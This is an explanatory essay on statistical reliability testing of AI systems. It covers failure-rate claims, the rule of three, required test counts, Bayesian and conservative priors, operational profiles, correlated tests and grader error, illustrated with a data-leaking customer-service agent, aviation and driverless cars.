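# Testing AI systems for high confidence in their behaviour, and the limits for rare and unanticipated situations

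## What a claim of reliable behaviour says

Reliability engineering is the study of how often systems fail and how we can know. Engineers have long applied it to aircraft, nuclear plants and railway signals, and now also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the language models behind chatbots and software agents. These systems get their behaviour from training on examples. A developer usually tests such a system before release by giving it many inputs and checking the outputs, then monitors it in use. Most of people's trust in AI systems is based on this testing and monitoring.

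In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system "assured" when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, for example no more than once in a million demands. A demand is one occasion on which the system must act, such as a request, a trip or an hour of operation. Whether testing can provide those good reasons depends on the exact claim.

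### The parts of a claim

Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent, a language model that answers customers' questions and can look up their orders and accounts. The agent handles one million requests a day, and it fails when it shows one customer's data to another. The company tests it on 10,000 requests, sees no leak, and announces that the agent "was tested and is safe". Nobody could check that announcement or later show that it was wrong. A checkable claim might be that version 4.1 of the agent leaks data on fewer than one in a million requests, for the mix of requests that customers sent in October, and that the tests support that limit at 95% confidence. This claim specifies a system version, a failure, a demand (here, a request), a mix of situations, a rate and a degree of confidence, and changing any of these makes it a different claim.

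The version of the system includes the model, its written instructions, the databases it can search and the software that filters its replies. If the company changes any of these, customers are using a system that nobody has tested. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate for the failure rates of AI systems and would require a new one after every material update.

A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement on a given demand. For a data leak, the requirement is harder to state than it looks. It must settle, for example, whether the agent fails if it confirms that a certain email address has an account, or if it tells a husband when his wife's parcel will arrive. Such cases must be settled before the test begins so that the grader (the person, program or model that decides whether a tested output was a failure) can apply the requirement.

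A narrow definition of failure can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Levy and Perl point out that no commercial air crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, the aviation software standard. Bloomfield and Rushby list the crashes linked to MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, among accidents that come largely from interactions between parts that often meet their requirements. Both statements can be true because software that meets a bad requirement has not failed in the narrow sense, even when the aircraft crashes.

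The failure rate depends on what counts as one demand. An agent that leaks on one request in a million leaks in about twenty conversations in a million if each conversation contains twenty requests. The difference is far larger in fast control systems. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the example of a system that receives ten inputs a second and must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its allowed failure rate per input is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

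A system's operational profile is the mix of situations it meets in real use, with their frequencies. Suppose the agent leaks only when a customer asks about an order placed by someone else, and then once in 10,000 such requests. If these requests make up 1% of the traffic, the overall rate is one in a million. If they rise to 10% before Christmas, the rate becomes one in 100,000, although the agent has not changed. MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, defines AI reliability as consistent adherence to behavioural rules across varied circumstances, and it separates ordinary use from use by malicious actors. A rate measured on ordinary traffic does not cover malicious use, because an attacker who finds the one request in a million that works will send it repeatedly.

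Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out, because its inputs are unpredictable and some of them trigger its faults. This is true even if, as Butler and Finelli grant, a program is in one sense simply correct or incorrect. If each input triggers a failure with probability *p*, the probability of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This assumes that *p* stays constant and that one failure does not make the next more likely.

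The confidence level in a claim describes the strength of the evidence for the stated failure rate. Testers never observe a system's true failure rate, so they calculate an upper bound on it from test results. "95% confidence" means that their procedure gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of test campaigns. If a claim states a rate without a confidence level, readers can't tell whether it rests on ten tests or ten million.

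### Four claims from one clean test run

After the 10,000 clean requests, people at the company might say "we saw no failure", "it passed the test suite", "failures will be rare in use" or "failure is impossible". These claims need very different evidence.

"We saw no failure" is a statement about past behaviour, and it is only as reliable as the grader that checks for failures. For example, a program that searches replies for card numbers will miss a leaked home address.

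"It passed the test suite" means that the system's result met a pass mark somebody chose. With a pass mark of 99%, an agent could leak on 100 of the 10,000 requests and still pass. Whether it passes also depends on how the testers happened to phrase the requests. Levy and Perl cite work in which leading language models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5% to 20% after small formatting changes that didn't alter the meaning.

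"Failures will be rare in use" is a prediction about future requests, and it depends on every part of the claim set out above. The clean run gives it only limited support. If the agent leaked on average once in 100,000 requests, 10,000 tests would still come out clean about 90% of the time, but customers would suffer about ten leaks a day.

The claim "failure is impossible" covers every request that anyone could send. A single leak disproves it, but tests cannot prove it unless they cover every possible request. Engineers can sometimes prove such a claim for part of a system. If the database software releases only the records of the customer who has logged in, they may be able to prove that the agent cannot fetch another customer's records, whatever the model does. The agent could still reveal another customer's information if an employee had filed a support note under the wrong name.

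Besides testing, confidence can come from analysis or proof, which examines how the system works inside. It can also come from monitoring, which means watching the system in real use and recording its failures. Monitoring covers the true mix of requests, but the failures affect real customers. Finally, confidence can come from supervisors, which are people, programs or models that check the system's outputs and can flag problems.

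Bloomfield and Rushby argue that high confidence in conventional critical systems comes mainly from engineers' close understanding of the design, with testing in support. They consider that understanding infeasible for systems that learn from examples, so they would trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can analyse. The alternative is to seek assurance for the AI component itself, through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. They accept that many systems need some of both approaches. For example, a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive the road, which probably requires machine learning too.

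### How rare is rare

An agent that leaks data in one of every million requests would leak about once a day if it handled a million requests a day. The same agent at a small firm with 100 requests a day would leak about once in 27 years. Most people would call the failure rare only at the small firm.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, sorted systems into three bands by failures per hour. The table converts these bands for the customer-service agent, treating the whole service as one system that receives about 42,000 requests an hour.

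| Band | Failures per hour | Leaks per request | Average time between leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reliability | more than 10⁻³ | more than one in 42 million | under six weeks |
| Moderate reliability | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ | one in 42 million to one in 420 billion | six weeks to 1,100 years |
| Ultra-high reliability | less than 10⁻⁷ | less than one in 420 billion | over 1,100 years |

An agent that leaks on one request in a million is in the low band, with a failure rate about forty times the rate at which that band begins. The comparison is a little harsh, because aviation counts each aircraft's hours separately and this count covers the whole service. But the company's customers and regulator will see the total for the whole service.

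The best-known target in the ultra-high band is commercial aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby show how this limit follows from the amount of flying. The rules require catastrophic failure conditions, which would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to be so unlikely that none is expected in the combined operating life of all aircraft of a type. For a modern type, that life is about 100 million to one billion flights, which at an average of 90 minutes each gives a limit of roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. Over a five-year service life, the same reasoning would require the customer-service agent's leak rate to be well below one in 1.8 billion requests.

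For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that weak assurance would correspond to a failure rate of about 10⁻³, modest assurance to about 10⁻⁶ and strong assurance to about 10⁻⁹, with perhaps 10⁻¹² for risks to human existence. They call these figures speculative because the right value depends on how many systems are in use, what people do with them and what harm a failure causes.

### Who chooses the acceptable rate

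The arithmetic that turns "one leak a year" into "one in 365 million requests" doesn't show that one leak a year is acceptable. Levy and Perl therefore propose that a public authority first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. Engineers then measure whether the system stays within that limit. They compare the authority's decision to setting a speed limit, because drivers who obey the limit still have accidents, and society has implicitly accepted that number of accidents in exchange for mobility.

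Aviation's figure is also a choice of this kind. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per ten million hours. Dividing this equally among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft gives each a share of one per billion hours. The European guidance document *AMJ 25.1309* describes the figure of 100 as an arbitrary assumption. Other authorities have chosen differently. In *RA1230 Issue 6*, Britain's Military Aviation Authority sets a design target of no more than one aircraft lost to a technical fault per million flying hours. Because this target covers all technical causes together, the closest civil comparison is the objective of one per ten million hours for all systems. The military target is about ten times more permissive.

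Comparison with people also leaves open how reliable a system must be. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby first derive a target for self-driving cars by asking for a tenfold improvement. But Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and they quote Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster. They conclude that the public may demand cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

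Levy and Perl claim that no major AI framework, including the European Union's AI Act, sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. This is still true of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which carries the Act's text as of July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable" and to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A threshold must therefore exist before testing starts, but the Act doesn't give a value for it. Similarly, the Commission's *Article 15* page requires accuracy to reach an "appropriate level", and the provider declares the level in the instructions for use. Even from a declared accuracy of 99.9%, a customer could learn very little about data leaks, because they could be a tiny fraction of the errors or most of them.

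The technical standards that support the Act could fill this gap but have not yet done so. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November 2026, according to the German standards body's listing, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Work on a separate accuracy standard began only in August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The one finished standard, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July, covers how a provider organises its quality management. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules, which leaves time for further standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives December 2027 as the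 start date for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

For now, the provider both chooses the threshold and tests against it. Levy and Perl object to this arrangement. They hold that the developer must not set the acceptable rate, because affected people should be able to see and contest it. The European approach has some merit, since one standard has to cover both a hiring tool and a medical device, and no single failure rate would suit both. This is a reason to have different failure rates for different products, but it does not show that the company selling the product should choose them.

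Levy and Perl's worked example also shows that a number means little without the rest of the claim. For an automatic braking system, they borrow aviation's figure of one in a billion per hour. They then compare it with the probability that a small disturbance to a camera image makes the system misclassify a pedestrian. That probability is per disturbed image, and the example doesn't convert it to an hourly figure.

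### Two positions on testing

People who agree on all of this still disagree about how reliable testing can make AI. The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes and responds to an optimistic remark from 2021 by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who said "we'll get there" if AI developers adopt the safety practices common in other engineering professions. Most technologies became dependable because people tested them, watched them fail and fixed what they found. Aviation supports this view, since airlines report incidents, investigators look for causes, and regulators order repairs. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even when the repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime.

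The opposing view is that testing misses the failures that matter most. Some are of a known kind but happen too rarely to be likely to appear in tests. Others arise in unanticipated situations, which nobody listed, sampled or tested. Butler and Finelli argue that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because the tests would take far too long. Bloomfield and Rushby respect aviation's methods but consider testing alone insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks. The essay that answers Achiam also objects that almost no one working on the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) is calling for a written specification, without which testers cannot say what would count as a failure.

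Much of the disagreement is about whether smaller failures give warning of serious ones. Correction works only when someone notices a failure and everyone survives it. If an agent leaks one customer's address every day, its operator has plenty of failures to investigate. But if the agent also has a fault that will expose every customer's records at once, in a situation that arises only every ten years, the operator may have nothing to correct until the records are exposed.

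## How many failure-free tests a claim needs

The best result a test campaign can produce is no failures, and how much that proves depends on the number of tests. Suppose the customer-service agent leaks data on a fraction *p* of requests, and the tests are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. Each test then has probability 1 − *p* of showing no leak, and all *n* tests show none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that leaks on 1% of requests gets through 100 tests without a leak 37% of the time, but through 299 tests only 5% of the time.

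A tester who has seen 299 clean tests can therefore rule out a leak rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. If the rate were that high, a clean run of this length would happen in at most one campaign in twenty. The same reasoning works for any rate. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Conversely, *n* failure-free tests give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence, ln(0.01) is about −4.6, so the number of tests needed rises to about 4.6/*p*.

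A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, because the probability of seeing at most one failure in *n* tests, (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, falls to 5% when *np* is about 4.7. The table gives the number of tests to two significant figures. Its last column shows how long the agent, handling one million requests a day, would take to reach the number in the second column.

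| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests, 95% confidence | Clean tests, 99% confidence | Tests with one failure, 95% confidence | The agent's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 300 | 460 | 470 | 26 seconds |
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | 4 minutes |
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 | 43 minutes |
| One in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 | 7 hours |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 3 days |
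| One in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million | 1 month |
| One in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million | 10 months |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 8 years |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, as does allowing for one failure. But claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. All these numbers assume that the tests are independent, that they resemble real requests and that the grader catches every leak. If any of these assumptions is false, a run with no failures is usually weaker evidence.

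### Passing the test

The column for one failure applies only if the testers planned for it. Suppose the company sets out to run three million tests, sees one leak, and decides to continue to 4.7 million. An agent that leaks on one in a million requests has a 5% chance of passing the first three million. It also has a 2.6% chance of leaking once in them and then passing the remaining 1.7 million. Its total chance of acceptance is 7.6%, so the company can no longer claim 95% confidence. It should have set the permitted number of failures before it started. If it repairs the agent after the leak, the repaired agent is a new version that needs its own tests.

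The test can also reject good systems. Butler and Finelli distinguish two errors, accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one, and a 95% confidence level limits only the first. An agent that leaks on one in two million requests leaks half as often as the claim allows, yet it would complete three million tests without a leak only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a company's agent would have to leak on no more than about one request in 58 million, which is far better than the one in a million the company wants to demonstrate.

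Public safety test suites for language models have far fewer prompts than the numbers of tests listed in the lower half of the table. Kaur examined eight widely used suites. AdvBench, one of the eight, has 520 prompts, so a run with no harmful outputs gives an upper bound of about one harmful output in 174 prompts. The largest suite has 2,100 prompts, and the same result on it gives a bound of one in 701. A model that produces a harmful output on one prompt in 10,000 would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts about 95% of the time.

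Kaur finds current suites adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare ones. Suppose a developer says that a new model has half the harm rate of the old one. If the old rate was one in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the rate has halved by about fourteen. If the old rate was one in 1,000, the same result multiplies them by only 1.3, and it would take about 4,600 clean prompts to multiply them by ten.

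### How long the testing takes

For an aircraft's flight controls, the same arithmetic gives test times too long to be possible. Butler and Finelli require a chance of failure of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. They calculate how long it would take to see the first failure with several copies running at once. The last column of the table below adds the failure-free time needed for 95% confidence, which is three times as long.

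| Copies on test | Average time to the first failure | Clean run for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 340,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 34,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 340 years |

According to Butler and Finelli, such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

Testing takes less time when a system receives few inputs and engineers can test it faster than real time. Under the same requirement, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a first failure on one copy is still 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. The wait falls to 1,900 years at one input a minute and 1.3 years at one input a day, because a mission with fewer inputs can meet the requirement with a much higher chance of failure on each input. Butler and Finelli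 consider this of little help for real-time control, because engineers can't reduce how often an aircraft needs corrections.

Running tests in parallel helps more with the customer-service agent. The company can run a thousand copies at once, so three billion tests don't have to take eight years. The limit becomes money. If each test cost one cent, including the grading, three million tests would cost $30,000 and three billion would cost $30 million. A cent may be too little. Butler and Finelli note that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

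Cars fall between the two, since a developer can build many of them but cannot speed up real driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula above, a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and their colleagues at the driverless-car company Waymo give a rate of 1.20 for 2024, which lowers the requirement to about 250 million miles.

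Those figures assume that the cars kill no one. If they do kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. More frequent events are much easier to measure. To show that they match the human rate of reported injuries, the cars would need 3.9 million miles without one, which is about two months of driving.

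In December 2025, members of a system safety mailing list argued about these numbers. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reproduces the exchange. Derek Jones asked why anyone should assume a fleet of only 100 cars. The study estimates that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Jones called this silly, because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The same fleet would cover the 275 million miles in about five months.

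Jones's sums are right, but Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replied that Jones was addressing a different question. Kalra and Paddock ask how a developer could show that a car is safe enough before it goes on the roads in large numbers. Data from a hundred thousand cars already on the roads can only show whether it was right to allow them there. Strigini compared this with aviation, where most types of large airliner have been safe, but authorities certifying a new type need to know whether it will be one of the exceptions.

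### Adding what the assessor believed beforehand

The calculations so far assume that nobody knows anything about the system before testing it. Their 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure, not the probability that this particular agent is safe. To get that probability, an assessor has to use Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior (what they believed about the failure rate before the tests) and updates it with the results.

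Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied it to a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They assume a constant failure rate λ, so that the chance of surviving another *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). Since nobody knows λ, they describe the prior with two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, which fix the shape of a gamma distribution. Roughly speaking, an observer with this prior reasons like someone who has already seen *a* failures in *b* hours, and expects a rate of *a*/*b*. After *t*₀ clean hours, the expected rate falls to *a*/(*b* + *t*₀). Averaging the chance of survival over all possible rates, each weighted by how plausible it now is, gives the reliability formula

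*R*(*t*) = [(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)]ᵃ

where *R*(*t*) is the probability that the program runs for another *t* hours without failing.

What should an observer with no prior knowledge put in for *a* and *b*? Large values stand for a lot of evidence, so the natural choice is to make both as small as possible. With a clean test this breaks down, because the resulting probabilities no longer add up to one. Littlewood and Strigini instead treat every failure rate as equally plausible at the start, which amounts to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The formula then becomes

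*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so after any failure-free period there is an even chance that the next failure will come within another period of the same length. This observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before there was an even chance of a billion more.

The formula also applies to requests. After the company's initial 10,000 clean tests, the agent has about a 1% chance of getting through its first day, with a million requests, without a leak. After three million clean tests, it has a 75% chance of a clean first day and a 50% chance of three clean days. The rule of three also holds for this observer, because after *n* clean tests the probability that the failure rate exceeds 3/*n* is 5%. Littlewood and Strigini find that Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within a factor of ten, unless the observer starts with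 extremely strong beliefs.

They concede that the "ignorance" prior is unrealistic, since engineers always know something about a program they have built. So they also consider an observer with real beliefs, who sees the program run for one thousand hours, about six weeks, without a failure. They ask what this observer must have believed before the test to conclude that the program meets the required median time to failure of one million hours, meaning an even chance of running for 114 years without a failure.

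Putting these numbers into the formula shows that *a* must be at least slightly more than 0.1, with a matching *b* for each value. With *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837, the observer must have given the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before testing began. The six weeks of testing raised this to 50%. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 332,333, the starting figure is 49.9%, so the test added almost nothing. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after a thousand hours of testing must have believed in it from the start.

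That is a little too strong, because the test can do more than the two examples suggest. With *b* at one hour and *a* at about 0.1, the formula raises an observer's probability that the program will run for 114 years without failing from 25% to 50%. But the observer would still need strong reasons for giving an untested program a 25% chance of running that long.

### Using only the beliefs an assessor can defend

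A prior that covers every possible failure rate contains far more detail than anyone knows. An engineer may have good reason to say "I am 90% sure that we met our design target", but probably has none for choosing *a* = 0.11 over *a* = 0.12. These invented details can determine the answer when tests produce no failures, but they hardly matter when tests produce many, because the data soon outweigh the prior.

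Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by requiring only the beliefs that an assessor can defend. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, and the assessor claims no more than that.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) reworks the RAND example in this way. The developer aims for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, or 1.09 deaths per ten billion miles. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets this target, perhaps because a simple, well-checked safety system can always bring it to a stop. The assessor also accepts that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail, and assumes nothing else about the death rate. How many miles without a death would the assessor need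 to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver?

The least favourable prior puts all the belief on two death rates. One is the highest rate that meets the car's target, and the other is just above the human rate, which makes it the unsafe rate that is hardest to detect. A 90% belief that the car is safe enough means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so moving from 90% to 95% requires improving the odds by a factor of 2.1. Each mile without a death improves them very slightly, because a car that meets its target is a little more likely to get through that mile without a death than one that misses it. Improving the odds by a factor of 2.1 takes 69 million miles without a death.

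An assessor who is 10% confident that the system meets the target starts with odds of 1 to 9. Those odds must improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. RAND's 275 million is between the two figures and close to what an assessor who started with even odds would need.

Suppose the customer-service agent's design target is one leak in 100 million requests and the claim is one in a million. An assessor who is 90% sure that the agent meets the target needs about 755,000 clean requests to reach 95% confidence in the claim, a quarter of the number in the table. An assessor who is 10% sure needs 5.2 million. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no tests, because the prior alone gives the required confidence.

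With this method, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim stronger than the design target, because the assessor never expressed any belief about failure rates below it. Zhao and colleagues regard this limit as a strength, since an assessor who wants to make a stronger claim must first give a reason to believe it.

A failure also raises the requirement more for an assessor who began with a strong belief. For a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the 90% assessor needs about 190 million miles without a death, but 3.9 billion if one person dies. An observer who started with every rate equally plausible would go from about 730 million to 1.15 billion. The assessor's requirement rises so much because they said only that the rate was below the target, not how far below. After a death, the least favourable reading of that statement places all of the belief at one death in 10¹⁵ miles.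 A death so early would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it counts heavily against the belief that the car met its target.

A prior that looks neutral can greatly reduce the number of failure-free tests a claim seems to need. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many failure-free demands it takes to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be failure-free. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the answer is 4,602. The paper then keeps only three facts from that prior: the probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The least favourable prior consistent with those three facts requires 46,861 demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the even spread of belief within each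 range, which an assessor may have assumed only because it was convenient.

Salako and Muhammad also warn that a prior which is cautious for one claim may be too optimistic for another. The worst-case prior for a limit on the failure rate differs from the one for the chance of a month without failures, so an assessor has to search for it again for each claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists recent extensions of the method to self-driving software.

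### The objection that engineers already know a great deal

People who build these systems often consider such calculations irrelevant, because developers don't rely on test miles alone. Before a car goes on the road, they have also analysed the design, run simulations and added emergency stops, so a calculation that ignores this work must exaggerate the testing they need.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message from the same exchange, Strigini (2025) accepts the premise. He considers the later work with Zhao more realistic than RAND's calculation because developers take so many precautions before a car drives anywhere. But he adds that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". If a company has tested for six weeks and claims a century, nearly all the support for the claim comes from the engineers' prior knowledge, so that knowledge needs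 the scrutiny people usually give to test results. Littlewood and Strigini likewise wrote in 1993 that strong prior beliefs must have "a scientific foundation".

This reply seems right. In the customer-service example, suppose the engineers say they are 90% sure that the agent will leak fewer than one record in 100 million requests, because the database limits which records it releases. The company may then test with 755,000 requests instead of three million. But it has to explain where the 90% comes from, such as the record of similar safeguards in other systems, and show that the figure doesn't already include the failure-free tests. Otherwise it would count the same evidence twice.

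Chambers, by contrast, finds these calculations too generous, because they assume that neither the system nor its surroundings change during the test. He argues that changing a single line of code, or one parameter of a neural network, invalidates any claim based on the hours before the change. Strigini agrees that the assumption is normally false but defends the calculation as a best case. If the test miles don't support a claim even when every mile counts in full, they won't support it under real conditions. He thinks the calculation is still worth doing because people continue to claim great safety on far too little evidence.

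Littlewood and Strigini describe two ways in which regulators had dealt with the problem by the early 1990s. In civil aviation, the guidance on software set no numerical limit on errors because its drafters found no method of estimating them that deserved enough confidence. It asked for good engineering practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. In Britain's nuclear industry, guidelines barred plant designers from assuming, whatever the evidence, that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 failure-free tests, which is feasible. Designers had to use separate protective systems to provide the rest of the plant's safety.

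## Checking that the tests resemble real use

Suppose the company runs three million tests and sees no leak. By the rule of three, it can claim fewer than one leak in a million requests, but only if the tests are a random sample of what customers will send and the grader would have noticed a leak. In practice, testers often write some requests themselves, use a program to generate variations on them, and have another model do the grading. Each shortcut weakens the claim, and the company can calculate by how much for several of them.

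### Drawing tests from the operational profile

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how two competent testers can disagree about the same system. A developer promises that a program will tell dogs from cats in 90% of camera images taken in Germany. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. The other picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and with that mix the program is right 90.7% of the time. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their separate results for cats and dogs by the real ratio.

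The same weighting applies to failures. If situation *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of real use and the system fails in it at rate *pᵢ*, the overall failure rate is the sum of *wᵢpᵢ* over all situations. Some established software testing methods ignore these shares. Combinatorial testing, for example, tries to cover many combinations of conditions with few tests. This finds faults well, but Wiesbrock points out that testers can't draw valid conclusions about accuracy in use from the results unless they also know how often each combination occurs.

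A company with good logs can draw past requests at random. Wiesbrock's method is for harder cases, such as a driverless train that has to detect obstacles on the track. Engineers first write an ontology, a structured list of the things the system can encounter, with their properties and relations. For the train, this covers the track, signals, road crossings, weather and the people or objects nearby. They then state how common each value of a property is on its own (the property's marginal distribution), such as the share of journeys that take place in rain. Finally, they describe how the properties depend on one another, for example that warm weather is more likely in summer. An algorithm combines these into a Bayesian network, a model that a computer can use to generate complete situations in realistic proportions. Testers turn each situation into a test.

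The dependencies can matter a lot. Suppose 1% of the customer-service agent's requests are about someone else's order, and 2% come from accounts that several people share. If the two properties are independent, 200 requests in a million have both, but if half of the requests about someone else's order come from shared accounts, 5,000 do. A test set that assumed independence would then contain only 1/25 as many of these requests as it should, and they are perhaps the ones most likely to cause a leak. Engineers could instead write down the probability of every property given every combination of the others, but Wiesbrock considers such tables impossible to maintain for a complex system, because one new category can force changes throughout.

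A profile is only as accurate as its numbers, and for a new product many of them are guesses. Even after release, measured numbers exist only if someone recorded them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that if developers do not collect information about exposure and operating conditions from the beginning, they may be unable to recover it later. For example, if the company keeps only its customers' complaints, it will never know how many requests about other people's orders the agent handled correctly.

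The profile also describes use only at a particular time. If the three million tests match October's traffic, only 30,000 of them are about someone else's order. If none of those 30,000 causes a leak, the tests rule out a leak rate above one in 10,000 for such requests. When the share of these requests grows tenfold before Christmas, the upper limit that the tests support for the overall leak rate becomes ten times higher.

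### Counting tests that are not independent

Writing three million requests by hand would be expensive. The company might write 30,000 templates and have a program make 100 variants of each by changing the names, dates and wording. An agent that handles one variant safely will probably handle most of the other 99 safely too, so they add less information than 99 new requests would. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it by calculating an effective sample size:

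*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of tests, *m* is the number of variants per template, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same template. *r* is 0 if those results are no more alike than the results of any other two tests, and 1 if they are always the same. With *r* = 0.5, the three million tests are equivalent to 3,000,000 / 50.5, or about 59,000, independent tests.

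| Correlation *r* | Equivalent independent tests | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 million | one in a million |
| 0.01 | 1.5 million | one in 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 280,000 | one in 92,000 |
| 0.5 | 59,000 | one in 20,000 |
| 1 | 30,000 | one in 10,000 |

Testers would see a correlation of roughly 0.5 if a few templates were faulty and the agent leaked on half of the variants of each. They would usually discover each fault within the first few variants and learn almost nothing new from the remaining ninety or so. With the same budget, the company would do better to test 300,000 templates with ten variants each. At the same correlation, those tests would give about as much information as 545,000 independent ones.

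The company cannot calculate *r* from a run with no failures, because testers estimate it by checking whether failures cluster in the same templates. They have to assume a value, perhaps one taken from an earlier version that did leak or from a more common kind of error. The cautious choice is to assume *r* = 1 and count each template as one test. Even that may overstate the evidence if one language model wrote all the templates, since they may resemble one another.

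### When the grader makes mistakes

If the grader catches only a fraction *s* of failures, testing a system with failure rate *p* detects failures at the rate *sp*. The upper bound on *p* from *n* clean tests then rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*ns*). For example, a grader that misses half of all leaks doubles the bound.

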